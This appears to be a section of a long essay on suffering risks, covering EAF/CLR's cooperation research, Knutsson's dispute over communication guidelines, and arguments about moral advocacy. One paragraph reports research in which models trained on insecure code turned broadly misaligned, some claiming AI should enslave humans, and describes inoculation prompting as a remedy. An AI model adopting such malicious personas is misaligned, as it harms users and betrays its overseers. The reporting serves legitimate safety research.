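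The test is the difficult part, because somebody must define in advance what counts as failure of the main goal. Gloor had proposed something similar in 2016 and expected it to be hard to choose criteria that people with different values could all accept. A strict negative utilitarian might accept a backup that had the system do nothing forever, whereas most people would want one that kept humanity alive.

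Gloor later lost confidence in most of his 2016 ideas. In his comment on Baumann's introduction, he called them inapplicable and "clumsy" compared with the best approaches to alignment, and said he disliked many of Baumann's suggestions for similar reasons. He now preferred topics such as bargaining and decision theory.

### Why s-risks led to cooperation research

By the end of 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had made the same change of emphasis. It considered conflict one of the most important, tractable and neglected sources of s-risks, mainly because powerful AI systems, or people using them, might threaten what altruists care about and carry out those threats. Its research programme on the subject, which Clifton (2020) sets out in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, has the broader aim of preventing "cooperation failures" between actors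 equipped with AI as consequential as the industrial revolution. These failures include destructive conflict, coercion and situations in which everyone loses because each acts in their own interest. The losses may grow massively as those involved become more powerful.

It isn't obvious why very intelligent systems would fight, since fighting wastes resources and some settlement would usually leave both sides better off. Clifton takes three possible reasons from James Fearon's work on war. The two sides may be unable to trust each other to honour a settlement. Each may have private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it. Or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide.

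Robert Powell's reply to the last of these, which Clifton reproduces in general form, can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a territory is worth 100 to each of two countries, one country has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for it, and each would suffer losses of 20 in the war. On average, war is worth 40 to the stronger country (60 minus 20) and 20 to the weaker one (40 minus 20). If both trusted a simulation of the war and agreed to abide by its result, they would avoid those losses, and the same odds would be worth 60 and 40. An indivisible prize is therefore no reason for rational agents to fight, but this solution requires them to agree on the odds and keep their word, which are the two remaining problems.

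AI systems might be better than people at keeping their word, because they may be able to inspect one another's workings or alter themselves so that they can't back out. Clifton warns that this ability to commit could also make matters worse. He uses a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Both score 0 if both swerve, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves scores 1 to the other's minus 1, and a crash costs each of them 10. If each driver goes straight at random one time in ten, neither has a reason to change, and they crash on average once in a hundred games. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can force the other to swerve, so each has a reason to do it first, and if both do it at once they are certain to crash.

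The research questions follow from these problems. Clifton asks which distributions of power among AI developers and states are least dangerous, and when openness between rivals prevents reckless commitments rather than encouraging them. Openness can encourage them because a party has less reason to make such a commitment if its rivals cannot see it. The programme also covers peaceful bargaining methods, the behaviour of existing learning algorithms, the ways people bargain when they supervise or use AI, and the theory of rational choice for agents with limited computing power.

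A 2021 overview from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes an experiment with a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. The researchers trained artificial agents with an existing algorithm and then paired agents from separate training runs, as if two companies had built them. The pairs often reached outcomes that were worse for both than another available outcome. This did not happen in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has a single obvious way to cooperate. Agents can fail to cooperate when there are several ways to do so and they have learned different ones. "Cooperation research" is an exact name for this experiment, which does not depend on any view about suffering.

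### Support from people with other values

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a cause or cure for risks of astronomical suffering*, call preventing s-risks "the common interest of many different value systems". That is true if nothing else has to be given up. The argument for cooperation research goes further, because even someone who cared only about humanity's survival and success would have reason to prevent conflict. CLR observes in the 2021 overview that conflict could kill everyone, make other existential catastrophes more likely, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of its potential.

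Other researchers have made the case for studying cooperation without mentioning s-risks. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published a summary of the paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that begins with driving on highways and scheduling meetings, and moves up to peace, commerce and pandemic preparedness. The paper inspired the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds and publishes research in the field. The foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), covers miscoordination, conflict and collusion among AI systems. Its 44 authors include Clifton and Oesterheld, but also Joel Leibo, Jakob Foerster and Edward Hughes, whose earlier experiments Clifton had cited in 2020 as signs that machine-learning researchers were becoming more interested in cooperation.

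This is good evidence that cooperation research is a real field and that CLR didn't invent the name as a cover. It is weaker evidence that people with other values would choose CLR's particular questions, because an author list doesn't show anyone's moral views and helping software agents schedule meetings does very little to prevent astronomical suffering.

A sceptic may also ask why people should work on this now, when more capable AI could later work out how to cooperate. CLR accepts that superintelligent systems will often find ways to do so, but replies that alignment may fail early, before people have trustworthy AI assistants to help them. Early systems will also have to bargain over the design of their successors, and competition may leave little time to think. How persuasive the point about early failure is depends on a person's values. Someone who expects failed alignment to mean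 human extinction has little reason to care how the surviving AI systems bargain with each other, unless they are also worried about suffering. CLR concedes that avoiding catastrophic conflict is "more clearly important" on views that give priority to preventing bad outcomes than on more mainstream longtermist views.

### CLR's research in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) settled on two main lines of research. The first concerns "personas", the bundles of personality traits that language models pick up in training. CLR staff collaborated on a study in which researchers trained models to write insecure code. According to CLR's *Research* page, the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to coding, and some produced claims that AI should enslave humans. In some cases, as many as half the responses were misaligned.

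CLR also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it when people use the model. In one toy experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model told to speak Spanish during training learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The researchers think the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

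According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), staff study personas partly because they consider malicious ones an especially worrying failure from an s-risk perspective. In unpublished work, they also investigated whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful. According to the review, OpenAI and Anthropic followed up on the original findings. One would not expect this from Baumann's argument about neglectedness, but an AI company has a commercial reason to avoid selling a malicious chatbot even if it is not concerned about s-risks.

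The other line of research concerns safe Pareto improvements, which DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines as changes to bargaining strategies that make all parties better off whatever their original strategies were. The simulated war, for example, keeps each country's chance of winning but removes the destruction, so neither country loses bargaining power by agreeing to it, and they need not agree on what would be fair. DiGiovanni worries that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might make commitments that rule out such arrangements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports initial tests of whether language models are willing to use safe Pareto improvements, and says that a staff shortage is holding the work back.

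"Cooperation research" describes this line of work well, but it no longer covers the empirical research led by Niels Warncke. He writes in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* that the main worry is the deliberate creation of suffering, and that the programme now includes motives for creating suffering that are unrelated to conflict. By mid-2026 his team had decided to concentrate on malevolent personas. The Center has changed its public description to match, and now says it works on "harmful propensities" in AI systems as well as failures of cooperation between them.

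### Priorities that drop out of view

Some work done or proposed because of s-risks isn't technical. Baumann applied "worst-case AI safety" only to technical measures, but said that moral advocacy, international cooperation and policy research might be just as valuable. Gloor's 2016 list of interventions included raising concern for "weird minds" and for suffering-focused ethics, and he said that FRI had already thought a great deal about this kind of work. A reader who knows the field only as worst-case AI safety would not guess that it ever included attempts to change people's values.

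EAF's plans for 2020 contain a longer list of subjects that it considered "very important" but left out of the cooperation agenda because they fell outside its scope. These included whether and how to advocate rights for sentient digital minds, population ethics, the moral relevance of artificial consciousness, and the risks posed by people motivated by hatred or sadism. The omission of rights for digital minds is particularly awkward because Daniel's unnoticed artificial minds suffer without any conflict between AI systems, so bargaining research would not help them. They need people to recognise that they can suffer and to care about it.

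The label did not cause all of this. EAF said it considered research on reducing s-risks more pressing than public moral advocacy anyway, and an agenda on one subject has to leave others out. But although "cooperation research" describes that agenda accurately, it does not cover everything that people concerned about s-risks think is worth doing.

A separate test is whether people with other values would rank the same projects first. Ingrid and Paul, whose exchange rates are 2 and 100, can illustrate it. Suppose there are three possible futures: a flourishing one with 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, extinction, which counts as zero, and a catastrophe with 100 units of suffering and no happiness. Ingrid values the flourishing future at 998 and the catastrophe at minus 200, while Paul values them at 900 and minus 10,000.

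An alignment project shifts one percentage point of probability from extinction to the flourishing future, and a worst-case project shifts one point from the catastrophe to extinction. Ingrid and Paul think both projects are good, but Ingrid values the alignment project at about 10 and the worst-case project at 2, whereas Paul values them at 9 and 100. Ingrid would fund worst-case safety first only if the same money could shift about five times as much probability. That could happen if the work is as neglected and tractable as Baumann hopes, but her values mean she needs much better evidence than Paul to fund it first.

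Now suppose the alignment project has a side effect of the kind Gloor feared, and near misses shift a tenth of a percentage point of probability from extinction to the catastrophe. Ingrid's estimate barely changes, from 9.98 to 9.78. Paul's falls from 9 to minus 1, so he would rather nobody carried the project out. FRI's staff spent their early years asking whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for people who want to reduce suffering. Gloor came to think the question mattered less once they looked for specific projects, such as preventing near misses, that people like Paul could support without opposing the aims of people like Ingrid.

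## The case for stating the values openly

Some people who share Paul's values think he should explain them in public, even though he may see little need to if he and Ingrid can back the same projects. Simon Knutsson objected to what he saw as a private arrangement between a funder and its grantee about which moral views writers should play down. Others, including the founders of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), think suffering-focused ethics needs people who will argue for it.

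### What Knutsson could show in writing

Knutsson began his essay *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them* in 2017, published it in October 2019 and last updated it in July 2022. In it, he argues that people in these circles were working behind the scenes to influence which ideas about ethics and value others wrote about. He did not accuse EAF's managers of malice. He thought Stefan Torges, the director who showed him the guidelines, was trying to help those who suffer in the way Torges thought best.

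Knutsson's strongest evidence is the text of the guidelines, which encouraged authors to apply them to scholarly publications. EAF sent them to him when he was employed by Stockholm University. An organisation may decide what its staff say on its behalf, but readers of a philosophy paper assume that no outside body has asked the author to leave out a conclusion. This objection would apply even if all the recommendations were wise.

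Knutsson was apparently not the only academic with doubts. On 26 July 2019 Torges asked whether he could tell "Nick", presumably Beckstead, that Knutsson felt uncomfortable endorsing the guidelines because of his academic position, "similar to GPI's reservations". GPI probably refers to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Knutsson agreed that Torges could give his academic position as part of the reason.

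He also objected to the recommended reading on moral questions. People who wrote or endorsed Beckstead's guidelines had written or co-written five of the six texts it lists by individual authors, all except Theron Pummer's. A similar problem arises in peer review, where a referee sometimes asks an author to cite the referee's own papers. The overlap could be innocent, since few people have made the case for a vast and happy future, and anyone looking for the best version of it will end up citing them. But Knutsson could not tell whether EAF had chosen the texts for their quality or because the other side wanted them included, and EAF did not answer when he asked.

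The message that came with the two documents was franker than EAF's later public account. Torges called them a "coordinated effort" and wrote that "we will promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". In return he expected more widely read texts to take EAF's perspective into account. EAF had already given input on important material at 80,000 Hours and on Toby Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. In December, EAF said publicly that its guidelines asked for more nuance about pessimism, but it did not mention promoting s-risks less.

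The most concrete case is the exchange about Knutsson's own paper, *The World Destruction Argument*. After a journal had accepted it, Torges asked on 26 July whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract, and offered to help. The title refers to a familiar objection to negative utilitarianism, that the theory implies it would be right to destroy the world to end suffering. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem. Suppose eight billion people have an average well-being of 5, and someone could painlessly kill them and replace them with eight billion beings whose average is 10. Total well-being would double, so if the right act is the one that maximises the total, the killing would be right, side effects aside.

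The paper therefore compares two theories by their worst implications and recommends neither. EAF was presumably concerned about readers who would see only the title. Knutsson refused, saying that the paper was already with the typesetters and that he reacted negatively to the question, and Torges let it drop. Someone else had also suggested a change after acceptance, and Knutsson did not find that especially problematic. He minded this request because it came from people who had just reached an understanding with Beckstead, whose views the paper challenges.

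A similar case followed in September, when someone quoted the paper on the EA Forum and asked how utilitarians felt about replacement thought experiments. Jonas Vollmer told Knutsson that he had spoken to the poster beforehand and might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. The post went ahead, but Vollmer, a manager at an organisation with money to give, had a view about which words people should use to discuss a published philosopher.

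### What he heard and what he inferred

Other parts of the charge, including the claim that the guidelines bound people EAF employed or funded, depend on Knutsson's account of conversations. He reports being told, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed the guidelines. He gathered that Beckstead had been involved in the part about pessimism, and that Open Philanthropy might not have made its 2019 grant to EAF without the guidelines. He also learned that Torges had contacted a philosophy professor who was due to give a seminar arguing that it is reasonable to think extinction would be good overall, but he did not know what Torges had said. He thought a warning about extremists would have been fine, but worried that Torges might have gone further.

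The Effective Altruism Foundation's own account supports some of this. The foundation wrote that it had worked with Beckstead to develop the guidelines. It expected its half of them to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. This strongly suggests that the guidelines helped with the grant. But a grantee can please a funder that has set no conditions, and nothing in writing shows that Open Philanthropy set any.

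In correspondence published that November, Knutsson (2019) asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended, explicitly or implicitly, on the guidelines, whether Beckstead had tried to influence their content, and whether he had done so as part of his job. Knutsson also asked about other grants. The communications officer replied twice that the organisation had nothing to add to its page about the grant, and that page does not address these questions. According to a summary that Knutsson (2019) published the same month, Torges answered none of his similar questions and said that EAF was not interested in engaging with him on the issue. Knutsson wrote to Beckstead in January 2020 and had received no reply by the end of the month.

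Both organisations could have answered Knutsson's main question with a single word, and both had advertised their openness. Open Philanthropy called it "a core value", and EAF claimed to strive for "full transparency". Still, organisations decline to answer hostile questions for many reasons, and Knutsson had already published his accusations when he wrote. He had also asked to publish the replies, but nobody gave him permission, so he summarised them. The refusals do not prove that there was a condition, but they left outsiders unable to rule one out.

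Knutsson's conclusions about motive are the weakest part of his case. He suspected that one function of the grant was to silence pessimistic views, and that its investigators were not motivated only by fear of violence. He reasoned that Beckstead, Ord, William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom had themselves promoted views like traditional utilitarianism, which can also justify killing, so if they worried about killing in general, they should have worried about their own theories. He thought they were more likely worried specifically about killing that would prevent a vast and valuable future.

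This is a fair point about consistency, but the two dangers differ in practice. The utilitarian argument for replacement requires somebody to create happier beings, which no fanatic can do, while the pessimist's argument requires only destruction. The other motives for the guidelines were also stated openly, since even the version Knutsson had lists better access to donors and closer collaboration among the expected benefits. His complaint is stronger when it concerns the secrecy of a bargain whose terms the participants knew well.

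He published without asking the people he accused for comment, though he had shared an earlier, substantially different version with some of them in 2018. His reasons included concerns for his own safety and a lack of time. He acknowledges that he lacks conclusive evidence for some of what he describes, and that some readers found his points weak while others called the conduct unacceptable.

There is also evidence that nobody suppressed the views very thoroughly. In June 2019, three months after EAF first drafted the guidelines, FRI added a passage to the published text of Daniel's 2017 talk saying it was "committed" to suffering-focused ethics. Knutsson's website lists a 2022 article he wrote on philosophical pessimism for the American Philosophical Association's blog. But he had a university post and didn't need EAF's money, so his freedom to publish reveals little about people who did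 need it and may have dropped a subject without anyone noticing.

### Whether the bargain was fair

A reader of EAF's plans for 2020 questioned the exchange of guidelines, though he did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Beckstead's guidelines asked longtermists to mention flawed futures and s-risks. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, already regard enormous suffering as terrible, so they give up nothing by mentioning it. EAF's guidelines asked suffering-focused writers to emphasise moral uncertainty, cite arguments against their own views and soften the framing of arguments against other people's views. Writers who did this were helping to undermine their own position.

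Ingrid can follow Beckstead's advice by writing something she already believes, that a surviving civilisation might contain vast suffering and that this would be dreadful. Paul has to tell his readers that most of his colleagues reject his weighting, and refer them to the best opposing arguments. To concede as much, Ingrid would have to write something like, "I give suffering only twice the weight of happiness. Some philosophers think that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, and these are their best arguments."

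The commenter asked whether Beckstead's text contained anything of that kind and named five ideas he would have liked to see. They included the procreation asymmetry (the view that there is a reason not to create miserable people but no comparable reason to create happy ones), lexicality (the view that some suffering outweighs any amount of happiness) and tranquilism (the view that pleasure is no improvement on a state free of craving). EAF's representative had already said that the text mentioned flawed futures and s-risks but did not give suffering-focused views as a concrete example.

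The first of his four replies to the objection was that both documents recommend mentioning moral uncertainty and the arguments that matter most to the other side, while representing one's own views honestly. This is largely true. Beckstead asks writers to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject, so Ingrid is supposed to say something about her weighting, but unlike Paul, she does not have to present the case against it. The commenter repeated this distinction in his next message, although he accepted that the exchange might be fair anyway.

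EAF's second argument was that balanced arguments would persuade more effective altruists, and that a better-established field of s-risk research would help too. Its recent workshops and drafts had received much more engagement than its earlier writing on suffering-focused ethics. The representative admitted that this was less clear outside effective altruism. Even within it, the comparison doesn't show that balance made the difference, because a research workshop differs from an ethical essay in subject, audience and format. The bargain could also work for both sides and still require more of one of them.

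The third point was that feedback from community members had been largely positive, but EAF had not collected it systematically, and the people most likely to object had left, as Knutsson had. The last point was that this form of cooperation was new and worth trying, subject to the promised reassessment. That was reasonable at the time, but it became much less convincing when the reassessment did not appear.

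The reply does not address the recommendation to leave the subject out altogether. It describes the guidelines as a request for "nuanced and balanced arguments", but that is their advice to people who insist on discussing the value of the future. Their general advice is to write about practical measures instead. This advice is a loss to anyone who thinks it important for more people to hold suffering-focused views, and an invitation to a workshop does not make up for it. The commenter made this point, but EAF's answer covered only how to persuade effective altruists.

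He also asked whether the guidelines would discourage someone from arguing that other causes deserve money more than preventing extinction does. The representative said that seemed fine, but that advocating voluntary extinction might inspire riskier content and depended a lot on framing and context. These answers are more permissive than Knutsson feared, though the representative gave them in a comment thread and said there was nuance he couldn't convey briefly.

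Knutsson offers a syllabus as evidence of how balanced the other side was. The Centre for Effective Altruism had compiled it for university lecturers, and when he looked at it in November 2019, its section on the far future listed seven texts. He judged that six of them essentially agreed on the ethics, and that the seventh, a survey by Hilary Greaves, didn't defend a view but left out pessimists such as David Benatar. Trustees of the Centre had written three of the seven. The Centre had endorsed Beckstead's guidelines by July, and its reading list did not yet reflect them, though organisations often take longer than four months to revise old teaching material.

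### Why advocates want to spread the values

Moral advocacy is more ambitious than correcting the balance of a bargain, because it tries to change what people care about. Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, a 2017 post on FRI's blog, lists several values that altruists might spread. They include concern for all sentient beings, consequentialism, general altruism, the idea that people should reduce s-risks, and specific ethical views such as suffering-focused ethics, which Baumann holds himself. FRI published this case for moral advocacy two years before the guidelines, and EAF later discouraged such work.

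Baumann argues that a small amount of concern may prevent a large amount of suffering. Few people care much about farm animals, yet societies have passed basic welfare laws and stun animals before slaughter. He thinks these measures prevent a large fraction of the suffering that would otherwise occur. A minority that cared about digital minds might similarly secure the least demanding protections for them. For this to work, the concern must include every being that can suffer, since people who love dogs do not necessarily do anything for pigs.

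Baumann also values advocacy because it does not depend on detailed forecasts. Technical work on AI is useful only if AI matters in roughly the way its authors expect, whereas people with better values can respond to whatever happens, including dangers nobody has yet imagined. He says this argument relies on three assumptions: advocacy must increase the number of people who hold the values, the values must lead to better actions, and human values must have some influence on the future. Uncontrolled AI might make the third assumption false, so a supporter of technical work could say that advocacy also depends on a forecast that alignment will go well enough for human values to matter.

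Brian Tomasik once made a numerical argument for advocacy, using the example of a utilitarian called Bob who wants the future to be full of matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Let P be the chance that humanity survives and colonises space, and let U be the number of people who share Bob's aim among the N people competing to shape the future. If other futures are worth nearly nothing to Bob, the expected value of the future to him is P × U/N. Raising P by 1 per cent would be as good for him as raising U by 1 per cent, so he should work on whichever he can raise by the larger percentage. Tomasik thought an organisation with millions to spend would be lucky to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 per cent, but could plausibly increase a tiny group of supporters by 1, 5 or 10 per cent.

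The argument depends on how rare the values are. If Bob's aim already had 50 million supporters, 50,000 converts would add only 0.1 per cent, and advocacy would lose its advantage. The argument also depends on how little Bob cares about other futures. If he values them at one ten-thousandth of his ideal, and one person in a hundred thousand shares his aim, preventing extinction is 11 times more valuable to him than if he gave them no value. An organisation that could either cut extinction risk by 0.1 per cent or recruit 1 per cent more supporters would then do slightly better by reducing the risk. If it could recruit 5 per cent more, advocacy would be more than four times as good. Tomasik expected even larger percentage gains for such a rare view.

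Tomasik's example is about someone who wants as much happiness as possible, but the same reasoning applies to a rare concern such as suffering-focused ethics. Baumann makes a similar point without numbers, suggesting that people advocate neglected values rather than popular ones. He thinks Tomasik owes his large influence to being among the first to argue that people should care about the suffering of wild animals.

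The Center for Reducing Suffering writes about its values directly, for instance in its *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, which Knutsson wrote with Magnus Vinding in August 2024. Vinding also disputes optimistic forecasts in public. His *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes* uses historical examples to challenge the idea that humanity is steadily becoming wiser and more moral. He does this without despair, allowing that people may hope the idea is true and should do their best to make it more probable. Under EAF's first recommendation he would have written about prevention without disputing the forecast, but readers who think terrible outcomes are hardly possible have little reason to prevent them.

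### Christiano's objection and the replies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom EAF's guidelines recommend as an optimist about the future, thinks altruists should generally not try to shape long-term values. In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) doubts that this is feasible, but says that even if it were, it "would not be particularly desirable". As Baumann presents the argument, spreading values is often zero-sum because when one group promotes its values, others promote opposing ones, and the distribution of values ends up roughly where it started.

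Suppose Ingrid and Paul each have a month to spare. A month of research on preventing AI conflict is worth 3 to each of them, whoever does it. A month of advocacy is worth 5 to the advocate and takes 5 away from the other person. If both do research, each gains 6. If both advocate, each gains nothing. But if Paul advocates while Ingrid does research, he gains 8 and she loses 2. Each does better by advocating, no matter what the other does, so both advocate and gain nothing, when each could have gained 6.

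Baumann replies that values are almost never exact opposites. Suppose a month of advocacy harms the other person by 2 rather than 5, because Ingrid welcomes some extra concern for suffering and Paul some extra concern for happiness. Each then gains 3 when both advocate. This answers the claim that advocacy achieves nothing overall, but research would still have been better in the example, giving each of them 6. Baumann accepts that cooperation is plausibly a good strategy because people with different values deal with one another repeatedly.

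His better reply is to divide advocacy into two parts. One gives people arguments on both sides and helps them find the view they would hold on reflection, which those of almost any moral outlook should welcome. The other merely promotes the advocate's own values, and only this part is uncooperative. Tomasik at first resisted Christiano's argument, but he eventually reached a similar position and came to think that compromise was more valuable than he had realised. He still defended using arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they care about, but objected to self-promotion that wastes resources.

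This distinction makes EAF's second recommendation look like good advice for advocates as well as for people who would rather avoid the subject. An essay on suffering-focused ethics is closer to reflection than to promotion if it presents the best objections. The first recommendation, to leave the subject alone, removes both promotion and reflection, and makes it harder for optimists to reflect because they would rarely meet the view that might change their minds.

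Baumann's examples of harmless advocacy are effective altruism and concern for animals, which he says few people actively oppose. Advocacy for suffering-focused ethics is harder to call harmless, because some adherents would prefer an empty universe to the large and mostly happy one that many longtermists are devoting their careers to creating. Other longtermists have opposed this kind of advocacy, and EAF reduced its own after their feedback.

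Critics also doubt that advocacy has lasting effects. Each campaign may provoke resistance that returns values to an equilibrium, and Baumann mentions that an American church's campaign against gay people may have produced more activists on the other side. Technology may also determine values regardless of advocacy. Slavery, for example, may have ended because industry had made it unprofitable. Baumann replies that causes run in both directions, and that the rise of democracy and feminism owed something to advocates. New supporters could also work on AI within decades, before their influence faded. Max Daniel objected that religious, political and philosophical groups already compete for people's attention. Baumann thought the larger obstacle was that few people are strongly altruistic and share his intuitions about suffering.

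He did not claim to have refuted these objections. He was "mildly optimistic" about moral advocacy and agnostic about whether it was more effective than working on technology. He suggested combining the two by influencing the values of the people who shape technology.

### Arguing about extinction in a journal

None of these replies addresses EAF's main fear, that somebody will act violently on an argument. *The Philosopher as Moral Activist* (2020), an article in *Essays in Philosophy* from outside the dispute, supports this fear. It argues that authors should consider moral consequences more when serious harm is at stake, and should weigh their confidence in an idea against what publishing it might cause if they are right and if they are wrong. By this standard, an author who is only 60 per cent sure that continued existence is worse than extinction should hesitate to publish, since a mistaken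 argument could encourage a catastrophe.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, shows how an author can discuss the subject openly and with restraint. He refers to the philosopher John Leslie, who in 1996 listed ideas that might make human extinction more likely, including negative utilitarianism. Knutsson suggests a similar list for s-risks, which might include the idea that creating more happy lives is important even if it increases extreme suffering, or that humanity has a cosmic purpose to settle the universe. He adds that even if an idea is a risk factor, that does not mean anyone should silence it. Because he applies this to ideas he opposes, it is more persuasive than if he were defending his own.

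His main argument starts from the ethics of risk, which asks when it is acceptable to expose others to danger, rather than from negative utilitarianism. Such exposure is harder to justify when the possible harm is severe, the person at risk has not consented, and somebody else would benefit. It is worse still, he argues, when the benefit is "pure", meaning it does not reduce anything bad. A driver may slightly endanger pedestrians to get an injured passenger to hospital before the injury becomes chronically painful, but not just to make somebody else's pleasure more intense.

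Knutsson thinks that efforts to fill space with happy beings resemble the second journey. The beings who might suffer cannot consent, and they would not be the ones who benefit, because a miserable future and a happy one would contain different individuals. The happy lives would be pure benefits, since nobody would be harmed if they never existed. He compares their absence to a lifeless planet, which he does not regard as a disaster. He openly doubts that positive value exists, but says that his argument does not merely apply that doubt.

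He regards the deaths and suffering of those killed in an extinction as a very large number of personal disasters. He thinks people should treat involuntary extinction, considered in itself, roughly like any other involuntary mass death, adjusting for the number of victims. He does not think the end of the species adds a separate moral loss. He concludes that people should prevent extinction only by measures that also reduce the risk of vast suffering, or at least do not increase it. He recommends preventing great wars and helping victims of aggression in ways that strengthen their defences, partly because people with other values could agree to these measures.

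Ingrid could disagree with Knutsson on several points. She could point out that ordinary parents also expose a child who cannot consent to the risk of a terrible life, and that most people think they are entitled to. Knutsson writes that not creating new beings is an exceptionally effective way to spare them disaster, and she might take this as a reason to reject his premises. She might also deny that a happy life counts for less because its absence harms no one. She can make these objections because he stated his premises. If he had written only that governments should prevent wars and support the victims, she would have agreed and learned nothing about why his priorities differ from hers.

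In an earlier draft, Knutsson (2022) considers what someone who thinks extinction would be less bad than continued existence may do. He discusses only moderate acts, such as deciding how much to spend on colonising space and how much on preventing terrible suffering. This gives pessimists a discussion of ordinary choices about priorities, so they don't have to work out alone what their view permits. Some readers may be careless, and a summary on social media could lose every qualification. But the guidelines' authors knew of no case of violence that such writing had caused, so the harm from publishing is as speculative as the benefit.

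### One organisation or two

The commenter who raised the asymmetry suggested that EAF and its institute could concentrate on s-risks and emphasise moral uncertainty, while a separate organisation, which people had already discussed, could emphasise suffering-focused views. EAF's representative did not respond to this suggestion. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has since taken on roughly the role proposed for the separate organisation, and Knutsson's 2025 article lists it as one of his affiliations.

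Separate organisations would let donors choose which kind of work to support. A machine-learning researcher could work with the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) without appearing to endorse an ethical theory, and writers at CRS could defend such a theory without putting a research partnership at risk. Keeping the budget and results of advocacy separate from those of technical research would also make it easier to tell whether advocacy works.

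The division has not been strict, however. CRS also publishes research on the causes of s-risks and how to prevent them, along with an article by Baumann on what different longtermists can agree on. Baumann commented on EAF's plans for 2020, and CLR's website still carries his case for moral advocacy. Outsiders alarmed by one organisation are unlikely to check whether the other is legally separate before judging it. EAF had worried in 2019 about becoming part of "a despised group", and a second organisation does not remove that worry, so CLR would still have a reason to ask CRS to be careful about what it published.

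## Whether careful framing won wider acceptance

EAF expected careful communication to bring it large donors, talented staff and closer work with alignment researchers. By the end of 2019 it had received a million-dollar grant and held a workshop with researchers from leading AI companies. It had also moved to London, settled its strategy and hired the main author of its research agenda, so it is hard to tell how much careful communication contributed.

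Whether careful framing won wider acceptance also depends on whose acceptance matters. A foundation can pay for research on AI conflict while disliking the ethics behind it. An AI safety researcher can use a result without asking what motivated the research, and a member of the public may think suffering matters more than happiness without having heard of s-risks.

### Funders

In July 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1 million over two years to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). At $500,000 a year, the grant would have covered about half of the $994,000 EAF planned to spend in 2020. EAF said the money was also for making grants to others, so the grant may have covered a smaller share of its running costs.

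In *Effective Altruism Foundation*, Open Philanthropy's page about its grant to EAF, staff wrote that they had felt ambivalent about EAF's work, although they liked some of its projects. They also valued preventing suffering, but thought that such speculative, suffering-focused work "needs to be communicated about carefully, and could be counterproductive otherwise". A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to focus more on objectives that people with different values share.

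This is the best evidence that framing mattered to a funder. It does not confirm Knutsson's suspicion that the grant depended on the guidelines, since a funder can want a general change of approach without requiring a particular document. But Beckstead, one of the two grant investigators assessing EAF, had also written the other half of the arrangement.

The grant was much more important to EAF than to its funder. Open Philanthropy recommended over $200 million in grants in 2019, so EAF's grant was less than 0.5% of the total. A foundation can make a grant of that size as an experiment, so the grant doesn't show that s-risks had become a priority for Open Philanthropy.

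EAF was not short of money at the time. It reported reserves of $1,305,000 in early November, which may have included part of the new grant. Its separate fund for s-risk work had made six grants totalling $221,306 and still held $600,000, partly because EAF had failed to fill a post for a grant analyst. EAF said it lacked a lead researcher with academic experience and management skills. If careful framing helped EAF that year, better access to researchers may have mattered more than the money.

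Support did not grow steadily afterwards. CLR had committed to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022, but Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* reports that a funding shortfall made its 2023 budget significantly smaller than the previous year's. By October 2026 CLR listed four institutional donors: Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy under its new name, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Community Foundation Ireland. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*, an entry on a site that aggregates grant records, gives a second-hand figure of $200,000 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 contribution. The donor list does not show whether any donor cared how CLR described its work.

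In December 2025 CLR was seeking another $400,000 for 2026. It wanted to hire one to three empirical researchers, a conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, pay for computing, and keep a year's reserves. It is a small organisation that has found several donors but can't be sure of its budget. It has grown since 2014, when it spent $28,422. EAF's 2020 budget was 35 times that amount, but it included projects such as fundraising from poker players, so the ratio exaggerates the growth of s-risk work.

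CLR treated careful presentation as a reason to fund an organisation. In August 2020 its fund gave $47,409 to Animal Ethics, which wanted academics and animal advocates to take the suffering of wild animals more seriously. The fund's managers explained in Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* that the subject carried risks, for instance that activists might call for the destruction of rainforests, but that Animal Ethics understood this and was "framing the issue in the right light". Open Philanthropy had reasoned similarly about EAF a year earlier. However, two of the fund's three managers, Vollmer and Gloor, had co-written the 2019 guidelines, so the grant to Animal Ethics is weak evidence about what other funders want.

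### AI safety researchers

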